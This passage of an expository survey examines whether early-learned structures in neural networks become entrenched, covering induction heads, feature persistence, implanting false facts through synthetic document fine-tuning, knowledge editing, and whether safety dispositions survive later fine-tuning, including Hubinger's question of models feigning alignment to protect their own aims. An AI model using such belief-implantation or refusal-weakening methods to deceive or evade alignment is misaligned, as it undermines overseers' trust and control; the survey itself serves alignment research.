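Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C followed B last time, so C is a good guess for the next token. Two heads in different layers can produce this guess. The first, a previous-token head, adds a note to each record:

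| Position | Token | Note added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | follows A |
| 3 | C | follows B |
| 4 | A | follows C |
| 5 | B | follows A |

The second, called an induction head, works at the last token, B. It finds the record with the note "follows B" at position 3 and copies that record's token, C, into the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an induction head cannot locate C without the earlier head.

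Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form within a short period of training. In the same period, models become much better at in-context learning, which means using information in their input without changing their weights. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with this period, and small models trained on different data also went through it. Afterwards, models were worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, as you would expect if induction heads were responsible for the change.

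Removing induction heads gives more direct evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences that they could predict only by learning from the sequence itself. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

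### Parts that need one another

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened while the circuit was forming. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers are their labels. The right answer is 0. The labels changed between sequences, so the network had to read them from the sequence it was given. For a long time it guessed between the two labels present and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

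To see what the rise depended on, Singh and colleagues fixed some steps of the circuit in their correct form from the start and let the network learn the rest. The transition normally lasted about 200,000 training iterations, but only about 75,000 when they supplied everything the previous-token head does. When they supplied everything except the final copying step, the network improved smoothly from the start.

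They concluded that three parts hold one another back: noting the previous token, matching the current token to those notes, and copying the answer. You can see why in a simplified version of their mathematical model. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the output be their product, which should equal 1. Under gradient flow, a grows at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, a grows at a rate of 0.9, about 90 times as fast.

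The previous-token head comes before the head that uses it in the computation, but the two develop together, unlike early and late steps in an embryo. The circuit may need little beyond these two heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in a minimal model with 19 adjustable quantities, three make up the induction head, which formed slightly faster when the others were absent. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and the length of the texts in each batch predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size.

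The dependence is also spread over many heads. In the network Singh and colleagues studied, eight induction heads used the output of three previous-token heads, with no fixed pairing. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and accuracy was still about 98% when that head was the only induction head left. Each head is therefore only weakly entrenched, even though the network needs at least one of each kind. These experiments answer the first of the three questions, but they don't test whether previous-token heads outlast other heads or become harder to change as more heads use them.

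### Grammar-tracking attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained versions of BERT in which a grammatical structure appeared first and grammatical ability followed. BERT is a masked language model, which learns to fill in words hidden from a text. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues measured how often the best heads picked out the word that a given word modifies. They tested grammatical ability with pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model has to rate that one as more probable, so guessing gives 50%.

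In all three training runs, the grammar-tracking attention appeared abruptly, and the scores on the sentence pairs began to climb soon afterwards. To test whether the ability needed the attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = (error on hidden words) + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. These are the averages of three runs after 100,000 training steps:

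| Grammar-tracking attention | Error on hidden words | Score after fine-tuning on language tasks | Correct sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout training, the model's grammar never improved abruptly. But it still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the normal model, so it had learned much of the ability another way. Its error dropped sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, and Chen and colleagues take this drop as the start of an alternative strategy. They suggest that the penalty encourages a model to treat a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. Rewarding the attention did not improve grammar at all and made other predictions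 much worse, so the ability seems to need a certain amount of this structure but not to benefit from more.

The permanent penalty has a weakness as a test of development: it prevents the model from using grammatical links at the end of training as well as from learning them at the start, and either could explain the lower score. The runs in which Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty partway through are more informative. After a brief penalty, grammar-tracking attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better, although this advantage faded with longer training. When the penalty lasted until the alternative strategy had formed, the usual surge in grammar-tracking attention never occurred, even after the penalty ended. Lifting the penalty while that strategy was still forming produced the worst models.

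The early strategy prevented a later one from developing, but probably not because anything had been built on it. The result resembles what happened in the two-pathway network, where the pathway that learned first left little error for the other to correct. Chen and colleagues also describe the two strategies as competitors.

The experiment shows that grammatical ability depends partly on the attention structure. It doesn't show whether the structure becomes harder to change once the ability depends on it, because the penalty always began at step 0. Researchers could test this by introducing the same penalty at various points after the ability appears, then comparing how long the structure takes to disappear and how much grammatical ability the model loses.

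### In-context learning that fades

Even when one mechanism clearly depends on another, the second may still change. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues showed this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), using a network much like their earlier one. This time each of 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the sequence or memorize it.

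To find out whether a network was reading labels from the sequence or recalling them from training, researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence. A network that reads from the sequence gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Early on, the network read from the sequence. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, it could do both, and after that it relied mainly on memory. The final strategy was a hybrid, because the network still looked for the remembered label in the sequence and copied it from there.

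The induction heads in the second layer stayed almost the same through this change, since both strategies need heads that find the right label and copy it. The heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, probably so that each label's record would show which character the label usually belongs to.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between saved copies of the network. When they replaced the second layer of earlier copies with the one from the end of training, the copies behaved almost as before, except those from the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

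The first layer is more entrenched than the second by Wimsatt and Schank's count, and the second layer did depend on it. At the end of training, accuracy on a test of the memory strategy was 98.7%. When Singh and colleagues removed only the first layer's contribution to the information that the second layer copies, accuracy fell to 59.3%, where chance is 50%. Yet the first layer took on a new role while the parts that depended on it stayed the same. The long period in which both strategies worked may have made this change easier, much as an older control probably still directed development of the fly's head end while Bicoid was taking over that role.

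The earlier, in-context strategy also benefited from the memory strategy that followed it. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only the in-context strategy could solve, it got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it a second layer that had finished learning the memory strategy. A mechanism can therefore form early with help from parts that training is already shaping for a later one.

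Two of their results look more like lock-in. They trained a network on data that only the memory strategy could solve, then switched it to the normal data. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late. However, a network with a fully formed memory strategy makes few errors on the normal data, so further training changes it little.

They also took second layers from various points in the memory-only run, froze them, and tried to train in-context learning around them. This worked with layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into the run, but not with later ones. Here the layer did become less suitable for another use as it specialized, which is some support for the idea that change gets harder over time. But because the layer was frozen, the experiment can't show how hard it would have been to retrain.

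The data determined whether in-context learning lasted. In the original task, the character to be labelled and its match earlier in the sequence were different drawings. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, which makes matching easier, in-context learning persisted to the end of training. The same change kept it from fading in a 12-layer transformer. In-context learning appeared first with both kinds of data, and it lasted when it was as good as the competing strategy in the long run.

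### Early features take up more room

Early features can look more important than they are. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several unrelated features of the same input. In the simplest case, a four-layer network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output repeated one of the inputs, and the hard one reported whether the sum of four others was odd. The network eventually got both right every time on new inputs.

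They then measured how much of the activity in the last internal layer each feature explained:

R² = 1 − (variation that the feature does not explain) / (total variation)

The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. When they also counted every other way of representing the four inputs, the gap closed and sometimes reversed slightly. A feature's share therefore depends on both its complexity and the order of learning. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in image and language networks, with some exceptions.

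Neither feature depended on the other in these networks, since each had its own output and the two were statistically independent. So an early feature accounting for much of a network's activity doesn't show that much has been built on it. The bias may also distort studies of persistence, because methods that look for features in a network's activity will probably find the largest ones most reliably.

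### Following features through training

Since 2024, researchers have begun to track individual features as language models train. Most use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity at each token as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature has a firing pattern, which is the set of tokens that activate it, and a direction, which is the combination of numbers it adds to that activity. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study how features form and how their directions drift.

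Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied the idea of generative entrenchment to two Pythia models, which are open and have saved copies from many points in training. They compared seven copies of each model and treated two features as the same if their firing patterns were similar enough. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training, and the majority were already present after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. They then removed these features together and compared the damage with that from removing a similar number of other features.

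| | 160 million weights | 410 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest quarter of features at step 1,000: share surviving to the end | 43% | 38% |
| Narrowest quarter: share surviving to the end | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rise in error without the persistent features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Rise in error without similar but less persistent features | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Rise in error without narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

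Broad features are ones that fire across many different tokens. For scale, the smaller model's normal error is about 2.9. The persistent features mattered more than the less persistent ones in both models, although the confidence intervals overlap in the smaller model.

Stecher and colleagues arranged features in a hierarchy based on overlapping firing patterns. By the end of training, 64% of the smaller model's active features came under the persistent ones. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether features with more dependents last longer, but it did not identify dependents by intervention. Two features can fire on the same tokens without either using the other. Broad features may also survive because they are directly useful in more places.

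In the smaller model, removing the persistent features did more damage as training went on, apart from a dip near the end. Entrenchment predicts this growth, but nearly all the damage came from 19 features that responded mainly to broken characters and other fragments. Removing the 32 features with a clearer meaning, such as those for words that open a sentence, raised the error by only 0.001. In the larger model, the damage from removing the persistent features stayed high without a clear rise.

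The persistent features changed more during training than their firing patterns suggest. By step 1,000 they already fired on much the same tokens as at the end, but their directions had almost nothing in common with the final ones. When Stecher and colleagues put the old directions back into the finished model, the error rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, about as much as when they removed the features altogether. The rest of the model had adapted to the new directions, so restoring the old ones alone did harm, much like putting an old amino acid back into modern Hsp90. Training had been able to rotate the features because the parts of the model that read them could change too.

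The survival rates are also uncertain. Stecher and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each copy of the model, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching features between separate autoencoders is error-prone, because two autoencoders can learn partly different features even from the same data. Some features that seemed to disappear may have survived without being matched.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided this problem by learning one shared list of features for several copies of a model at once. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as "the dogs bark", in three models with about a billion weights each. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's choice of verb at each point in training. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on grammatical tests rose from near 50% to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then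 stayed level until 286 billion. The features behind it kept changing:

| What the feature responds to | Share of its effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| the word piece "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Bayazit and colleagues selected these examples, so we can't infer from them what proportion of features persists. The examples do show that an early feature can lose its role in a task while the model still performs the task equally well. A feature can also regain its role, as the one for "man" did.

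### The same ability in different heads

Attention heads replace one another in a similar way during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B at first carried nearly all the information about whether a verb should be singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end of training. None of the models in the study had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the model's behaviour had settled. This resembles developmental system drift in animals.

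A head that helps with a task early in training can later make the result worse. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) followed three heads in one layer that contributed to the same task at different times. By step 32,000, removing either of the two heads that had mattered earlier improved the result. In *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), the share of active heads in another model rose from about 11% to 41% during training, and heads often moved in and out of specialized roles.

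*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) reports that the attention weights in some lower layers remained relatively stable while those in later layers kept growing. This fits generative entrenchment, since more layers depend on the lower ones, but lower layers may also settle early for other reasons.

A feature can stay the same even when the attention heads that carry it change. For example, a different head might start delivering to the verb the information that its subject is plural. To test whether later learning had locked such a feature in place, researchers would have to take copies of the model saved at several points in training, train each one to represent the feature differently, and see whether the later copies took longer.

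## Implanting a fact that contradicts much of what a model knows

Factual beliefs offer another test of entrenchment, because some facts have many more consequences than others. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. A planet's year would then grow with the square of its distance from the sun, instead of the 1.5 power. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 27 Earth years instead of 12. Tides and satellites would behave differently too. If cakes baked best at 450°F instead of 350°F, little would change outside baking. If a model's other knowledge depends on its facts in the way Wimsatt described, the claim about gravity should be much harder to implant than the claim about cakes.

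### Documents from a false world

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. A language model lists the kinds of document in that world that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then plans, writes and revises specific documents of each kind. The researchers then fine-tune the target model to predict this text, much as in pretraining. Anthropic also uses such documents to shape the dispositions of its Claude models, but the tests described here concern facts.

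In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. They sorted the claims into four classes, two of which refer to the model's cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

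| Class | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge |
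| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science or history |

The description of the false world also covers some of the claim's consequences, such as whether the Earth's year changes under the new law of gravity. The training can therefore change a fact and some of its consequences together, much as restoring several old amino acids in Hsp90 together did less harm than restoring them one at a time. More varied documents helped for the same reason. With the total held at 40,000, they hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones.

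### How deeply the models believed

Here, a model believes a claim to the extent that it answers and acts as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model believed a claim in three ways. First, they tested whether it used the cake claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Second, they tested whether the belief held up when challenged. They told the model that its recent training had contained something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones.

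The models used most of the implanted claims in related tasks and kept asserting them when challenged, but the egregious claims held up less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Training may have changed how the model calculates without changing the older knowledge it uses to evaluate a text. Similarly, one reader in the ten-reader network could reverse while the shared weight stayed the same.

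Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true, again except for the egregious ones. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to detect the false ones. These probes missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims, but caught most of the others. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been responding to that difference.

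Less plausible claims also needed more training. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and belief in the egregious claims kept growing after that. Training on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones, for the same number of steps, reduced belief in one egregious claim from 80% to 50%. The model still believed the more plausible claims. Adding a warning that the documents were false also weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

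Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern. In their strictest test, the model read descriptions of both the true and the false world and judged which was more likely. The model chose the false world less often for less plausible classes of claim.

### Plausibility is not a count of consequences

These results fit the prediction, but neither team counted the consequences of each claim. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by rules of thumb for how hard they would be to implant. Wang and colleagues' egregious class includes the claims about gravity and cakes, a claim that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and a claim that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are. A new dwarf planet would change little outside astronomy, but variable arithmetic would undermine almost everything involving numbers. Because the class mixes claims this different, its average can't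 show whether the number of consequences matters.

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict success from the probability that the original model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. On most measures, this explained roughly 60% of the variation among the 24 claims. For a claim to become as likely as the truth, training has to raise its log-odds by

ln((1 − p) / p)

where p is its probability beforehand. This is 2.2 if p is 0.1 and 6.9 if p is 0.001. An improbable claim should therefore need more training even if nothing follows from it, and a model may find a claim improbable for many reasons.

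A small study published as a forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, implanted three of the egregious claims in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. It used a probe to estimate the probability that the model gave to each claim. These are the results for the larger model:

| False claim | Documents | Probability before | Probability after | Change in related statements |
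|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes need a hotter oven and frozen butter | 40,000 | 0.09 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.85 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 80,000 | 0.40 | 0.94 | +0.16 |

The claim with by far the most consequences moved the furthest, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because that claim also had twice as many documents as the cake claim and started from a higher probability. The dwarf planet claim was hardly egregious for this model, which already gave it a probability of 0.85.

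The study also found that probabilities of related statements changed more when they started near 0 or 1 than when they started near the middle, so confidence did not make them stable. Part of this effect is unavoidable because a probability near 0 has little room to fall, but unrelated statements did not show the same trend.

Contradiction cannot explain every failure either. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model to accept any claim that appeared between two tags in its prompt. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the share of answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% as the number of training claims grew to 10,000. The egregious claims were still weak when the model was challenged, but so were claims about events after its training cutoff, which contradict nothing it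 had learned. Sutradhar and Roger think the model attributed these later claims to the prompt because it had no other information about the events.

### Edits that leave the consequences behind

In a model, a fact's logical consequences may not depend on that fact. A model could learn directly from text that the Colosseum is in Italy, without working it out from the location of Rome. Implanting a new location for Rome would then leave the model still placing the Colosseum in Italy.

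Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model, by altering selected weights, also changes the facts that follow from it. They called the further changes that an edit requires its ripple effects, and measured its severity by the number of facts affected. They kept only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, but average accuracy was still only 38 to 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, it beat the editing method ROME by 29 percentage points. The model could evidently work out many consequences from a fact in its prompt that it missed when the same fact was edited into its weights.

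In a sample of ROME's failures, however, the model gave its original answer in only 20 to 27% of cases, depending on the model, and otherwise gave a wrong answer or none. ROME also damaged facts that did not follow from the edit, so these failures may not show damage spreading specifically to dependent facts. In GPT-2, an early language model, accuracy on other facts about the same subject, which should not have changed, was only 37.6%. Synthetic documents can also cause wide damage. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on a single false claim made it worse at telling real things from invented ones.

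Newer editing methods have improved some of this. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three methods on 100 edits about popular subjects. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, the model should then correctly answer who the brother's sibling is, what the brother does for a living, and who the brother of the founder of Prince's record label is.

| Method | The new brother's sibling | The new brother's profession | The label founder's brother |
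|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19% | 26% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 21% | 48% | 0% |
| SUIT | 26% | 50% | 0% |

Each column gives accuracy on one kind of question. Even these scores may be too high, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the questions about consequences in its test set, the answer appeared word for word in the edit. PropMEND trains a separate network to make edits that spread to their consequences.

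*ChainEdit* (2025) explicitly edits some of the consequences as well. When an edit gives someone a new father, the method queries the model for the new father's spouse and then edits who the person's mother is to match. If a model computed the consequences from the stored fact, the second edit should be unnecessary, unless the first edit changed only one of several places where the model stores the fact.

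Comparing gradients shows more directly whether two facts share weights. For a small training step on fact A with learning rate η, the change in the log-probability of fact B is approximately

η × (gradient for A) · (gradient for B)

where each gradient is that of the fact's own log-probability. If the gradients are perpendicular, learning A leaves B alone. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates the success of ripple effects to the similarity of such gradients. But the product is the same in both directions, so it can't show which fact depends on the other.

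### Common facts

A fact with many consequences also tends to appear often in the training text, either stated or implied, so frequency alone could make it hard to change. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's accuracy on logical consequences in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. They suggested that severity explains the gap, because popular subjects have more related facts.

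The two are hard to separate in their data. The popular subjects averaged 115 facts each in Wikidata, the database the researchers used, against 13 for the random subjects, or about nine times as many. But the popular subjects' Wikipedia pages had 7,377 views a day against 68, over a hundred times as many. Text about a famous person also states many of the consequences outright, so a model doesn't have to derive as many of them. And because the researchers kept only successful edits, the low score shows that the consequences failed to follow, not that the original fact was hard to change.

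Earlier work cited by Slocum and colleagues also points to frequency, suggesting that models tend to adopt the more frequent claim when training texts conflict. The ten-reader network also gives a reason to doubt that the law of gravity's consequences protected it during fine-tuning. They could protect it only if the training data still tested them, and 40,000 general web pages probably contain little about orbits. Consequences may matter more afterwards, when someone challenges the model, because the model has more reasons to reject a claim that contradicts more of its knowledge. This would explain why the model used the false law in calculations but rejected it on inspection.

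None of the studies cited here separates the effect of how often a fact appears in training from the effect of how much else depends on it. Researchers could do this by pretraining a small model on text about two invented coastal towns, with 200 passages about each. For the first town, all 200 would state that it is on the coast. For the second, 100 would state this and the other 100 would describe its harbour, ferries and tides. Researchers would then train the model to place both towns inland. If the second town's location proved harder to change, repetition alone could not be the reason, although they would still have to show that the model infers the harbour from the coastal location.

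None of these studies varied when the model first learned a fact, either. The before-cutoff claims concern recent events, but pretraining usually mixes old and new text, so a model may encounter text about a golfer's decision in 2022 before text about Newton.

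## Changing dispositions acquired in pretraining

A disposition affects a model's behaviour in situations that have little else in common. A model that tends to refuse harmful requests, for example, should do so whether the request is about poison or tax fraud. If all these refusals depend on one internal feature, then on Wimsatt's account that feature should be hard to change, because so many behaviours depend on it. Developers nevertheless try to change dispositions by fine-tuning on far less text than was used in pretraining.

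### Two views of early dispositions

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes how a disposition could maintain itself. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, Turner's research centre at the time, describes a shard as an influence on decisions, built up by past rewards and activated in certain contexts. When a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend, become stronger. The forum entry *shard theory* adds that reward also strengthens the circuits behind the shard, making the shard more likely to trigger again in similar situations. Someone who values friends will then see them more often and receive more smiles.

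This feedback occurs only when a learner's actions affect what it learns from next. A model's actions have some of this effect in reinforcement learning, but in pretraining its predictions don't change which text it sees next. Shard theory therefore gives more reason to expect dispositions to persist if they were acquired through reinforcement than if they were acquired in pretraining.

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked more generally whether a model might behave well in training only to protect aims of its own. He thought the answer could depend on the order in which the model learns things. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, and an outcome is likely only if training has already built the internal structures that outcome requires. Under low path dependence, training reaches much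 the same simple solution whatever happened early on.

Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes handle new kinds of examples very differently, which suggests high path dependence. But a network learning arithmetic can spend a long time on useless solutions and still arrive at the exact method, which suggests low path dependence. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, so he explains how early dispositions could persist but doesn't predict that they will.

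A related post, *path dependence in ml inductive biases*, divides path dependence into claims that could each be true without the others. One is that early circuits survive, and another is that early interventions have lasting effects. The post also suggests that a feature learned early can "screen off" others by already doing what they would do. The early feature would then persist without other features depending on it, as in the two-pathway network.

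The opposing view is that later training can redirect a disposition easily. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, and a model that predicts it well must be able to imitate all of them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) describes a pretrained model as having a distribution of aligned behaviours (those its developers intend) and misaligned ones, from which it draws when asked to play a particular character. If that description is right, fine-tuning may only need to make some of these behaviours more likely, without building new ones or removing old ones.

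### Rebound after fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that pretrained dispositions persist comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They claim that language models are elastic, meaning they resist fine-tuning at first and tend to return to their pretrained behaviour ("rebound") when further training disturbs them.

To measure it, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They scored each model by the share of positive reviews among those it wrote. A second experiment used safe and unsafe answers to users' questions. In both experiments, scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models that had received more positive training started with higher scores but ended with lower ones.

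Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues found the same trend with more pretraining, using copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They interpret the fast phase as a return from far away and the slow phase as resistance near the pretrained state. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which applies the idea to models that developers fine-tune repeatedly, likewise describes a restoring force that grows with distance from the pretrained state.

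These scores cannot show whether a model is returning to its earlier behaviour or just learning from the new examples. Training on negative reviews makes a model write them, so the score would fall even if nothing pulled the model back. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn the new style. The effect also appeared when Ji and colleagues trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so it is not specific to good behaviour, but the same objection applies. Learning alone less easily explains why models with more positive training ended with lower scores.

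Their test of resistance has a similar problem. They saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning and had each write answers to new prompts. Then they trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.096 down to 0.0002. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable text.

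Neither experiment measures entrenchment directly, because neither tests whether a pretrained tendency becomes harder to change as pretraining continues. Ji and colleagues measured how quickly the fine-tuned tendency disappeared, and longer pretraining could speed up that loss simply by making the whole model more fragile, as it seemed to do in OLMo-1B.

### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for rebound, which starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the prediction error therefore shortens the compressed text.

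Next, they treat the pretraining text, the alignment data and a small amount of later data as one collection that the model compresses together. The probability the model gives any continuation is an average over the three datasets, weighted by their sizes. If the pretraining text is k times as large as the alignment data, they find that slightly increasing the later data changes the compression of the alignment data about k times as fast as that of the pretraining text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

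You can obtain the same proportion more simply. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and L₁ and L₂ the average losses on them. If training has minimized the total N₁L₁ + N₂L₂, no small change to the weights can alter that total much, so

N₁ΔL₁ + N₂ΔL₂ ≈ 0

When there is a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment data, a change that raises the alignment loss by 0.1 lowers the pretraining loss by only 0.0001.

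In this version, one loss rises as the other falls, whereas in the theorem of Ji and colleagues both compression rates move in the same direction. The results differ because their proof drops a term for the pretraining text that is as large as the result it keeps. With that term restored, their calculation also gives opposite directions. The new data then determine which gets worse, so the mathematics alone does not show that a disturbed model returns to its pretrained behaviour.

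A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the model learns all the data together. In practice, alignment data come last, when developers have usually stopped training on the pretraining text. The loss on that text no longer affects the weights, so nothing in the training objective pulls the model back toward it. The order of the datasets also has no effect in the calculation. A large dataset would have the same advantage if the model learned it last, so the argument is about the amount of data rather than about later learning depending on earlier learning. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

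### Removing a disposition or masking it

Fine-tuning can remove whatever produces a disposition, or it can mask the disposition by adding something that suppresses it while the source remains. Masking occurred in the models trained on an artificial grammar, which stopped producing certain forms long before they lost the ability to interpret them. Researchers can tell removal from masking by training the model on something unrelated and checking whether the old behaviour comes back.

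Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this with models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text by how harmful it was, then prepared several kinds of pretraining data. In one, a language model had rewritten harmful passages to explain their context and risks. Others contained conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, or moral lessons based on such conversations. All the models then received the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusals, and afterwards they all complied with very few harmful requests. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again.

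| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| also harmful text, rewritten | 33.6% |
| also refusals | 25.1% |
| also moral lessons | 20.0% |
| also warning tags, used to screen the model's output | about 8% |

The models had looked equally safe before the mathematics training, so a low rate of harmful answers did not show that fine-tuning had made them robustly safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that models retain harmful patterns from pretraining and that later training only suppresses them.

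The second row of the table complicates this explanation. The model pretrained only on the safest text had little harmful material to learn such patterns from, yet it complied most often. It had probably learned to follow instructions in general and to refuse some of them, and the mathematics training weakened the refusals. A general willingness to answer may have returned, rather than a disposition towards harm. Both explanations imply that the refusals masked an underlying tendency.

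The warning tags allow a rough comparison of early and late training. Maini and colleagues inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time when the model had seen the tags in pretraining, but about 30% when it had seen them only in instruction training. However, the first model had also seen far more tagged text, so the gap could be due to quantity as well as timing.

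### Moving safety data earlier or later

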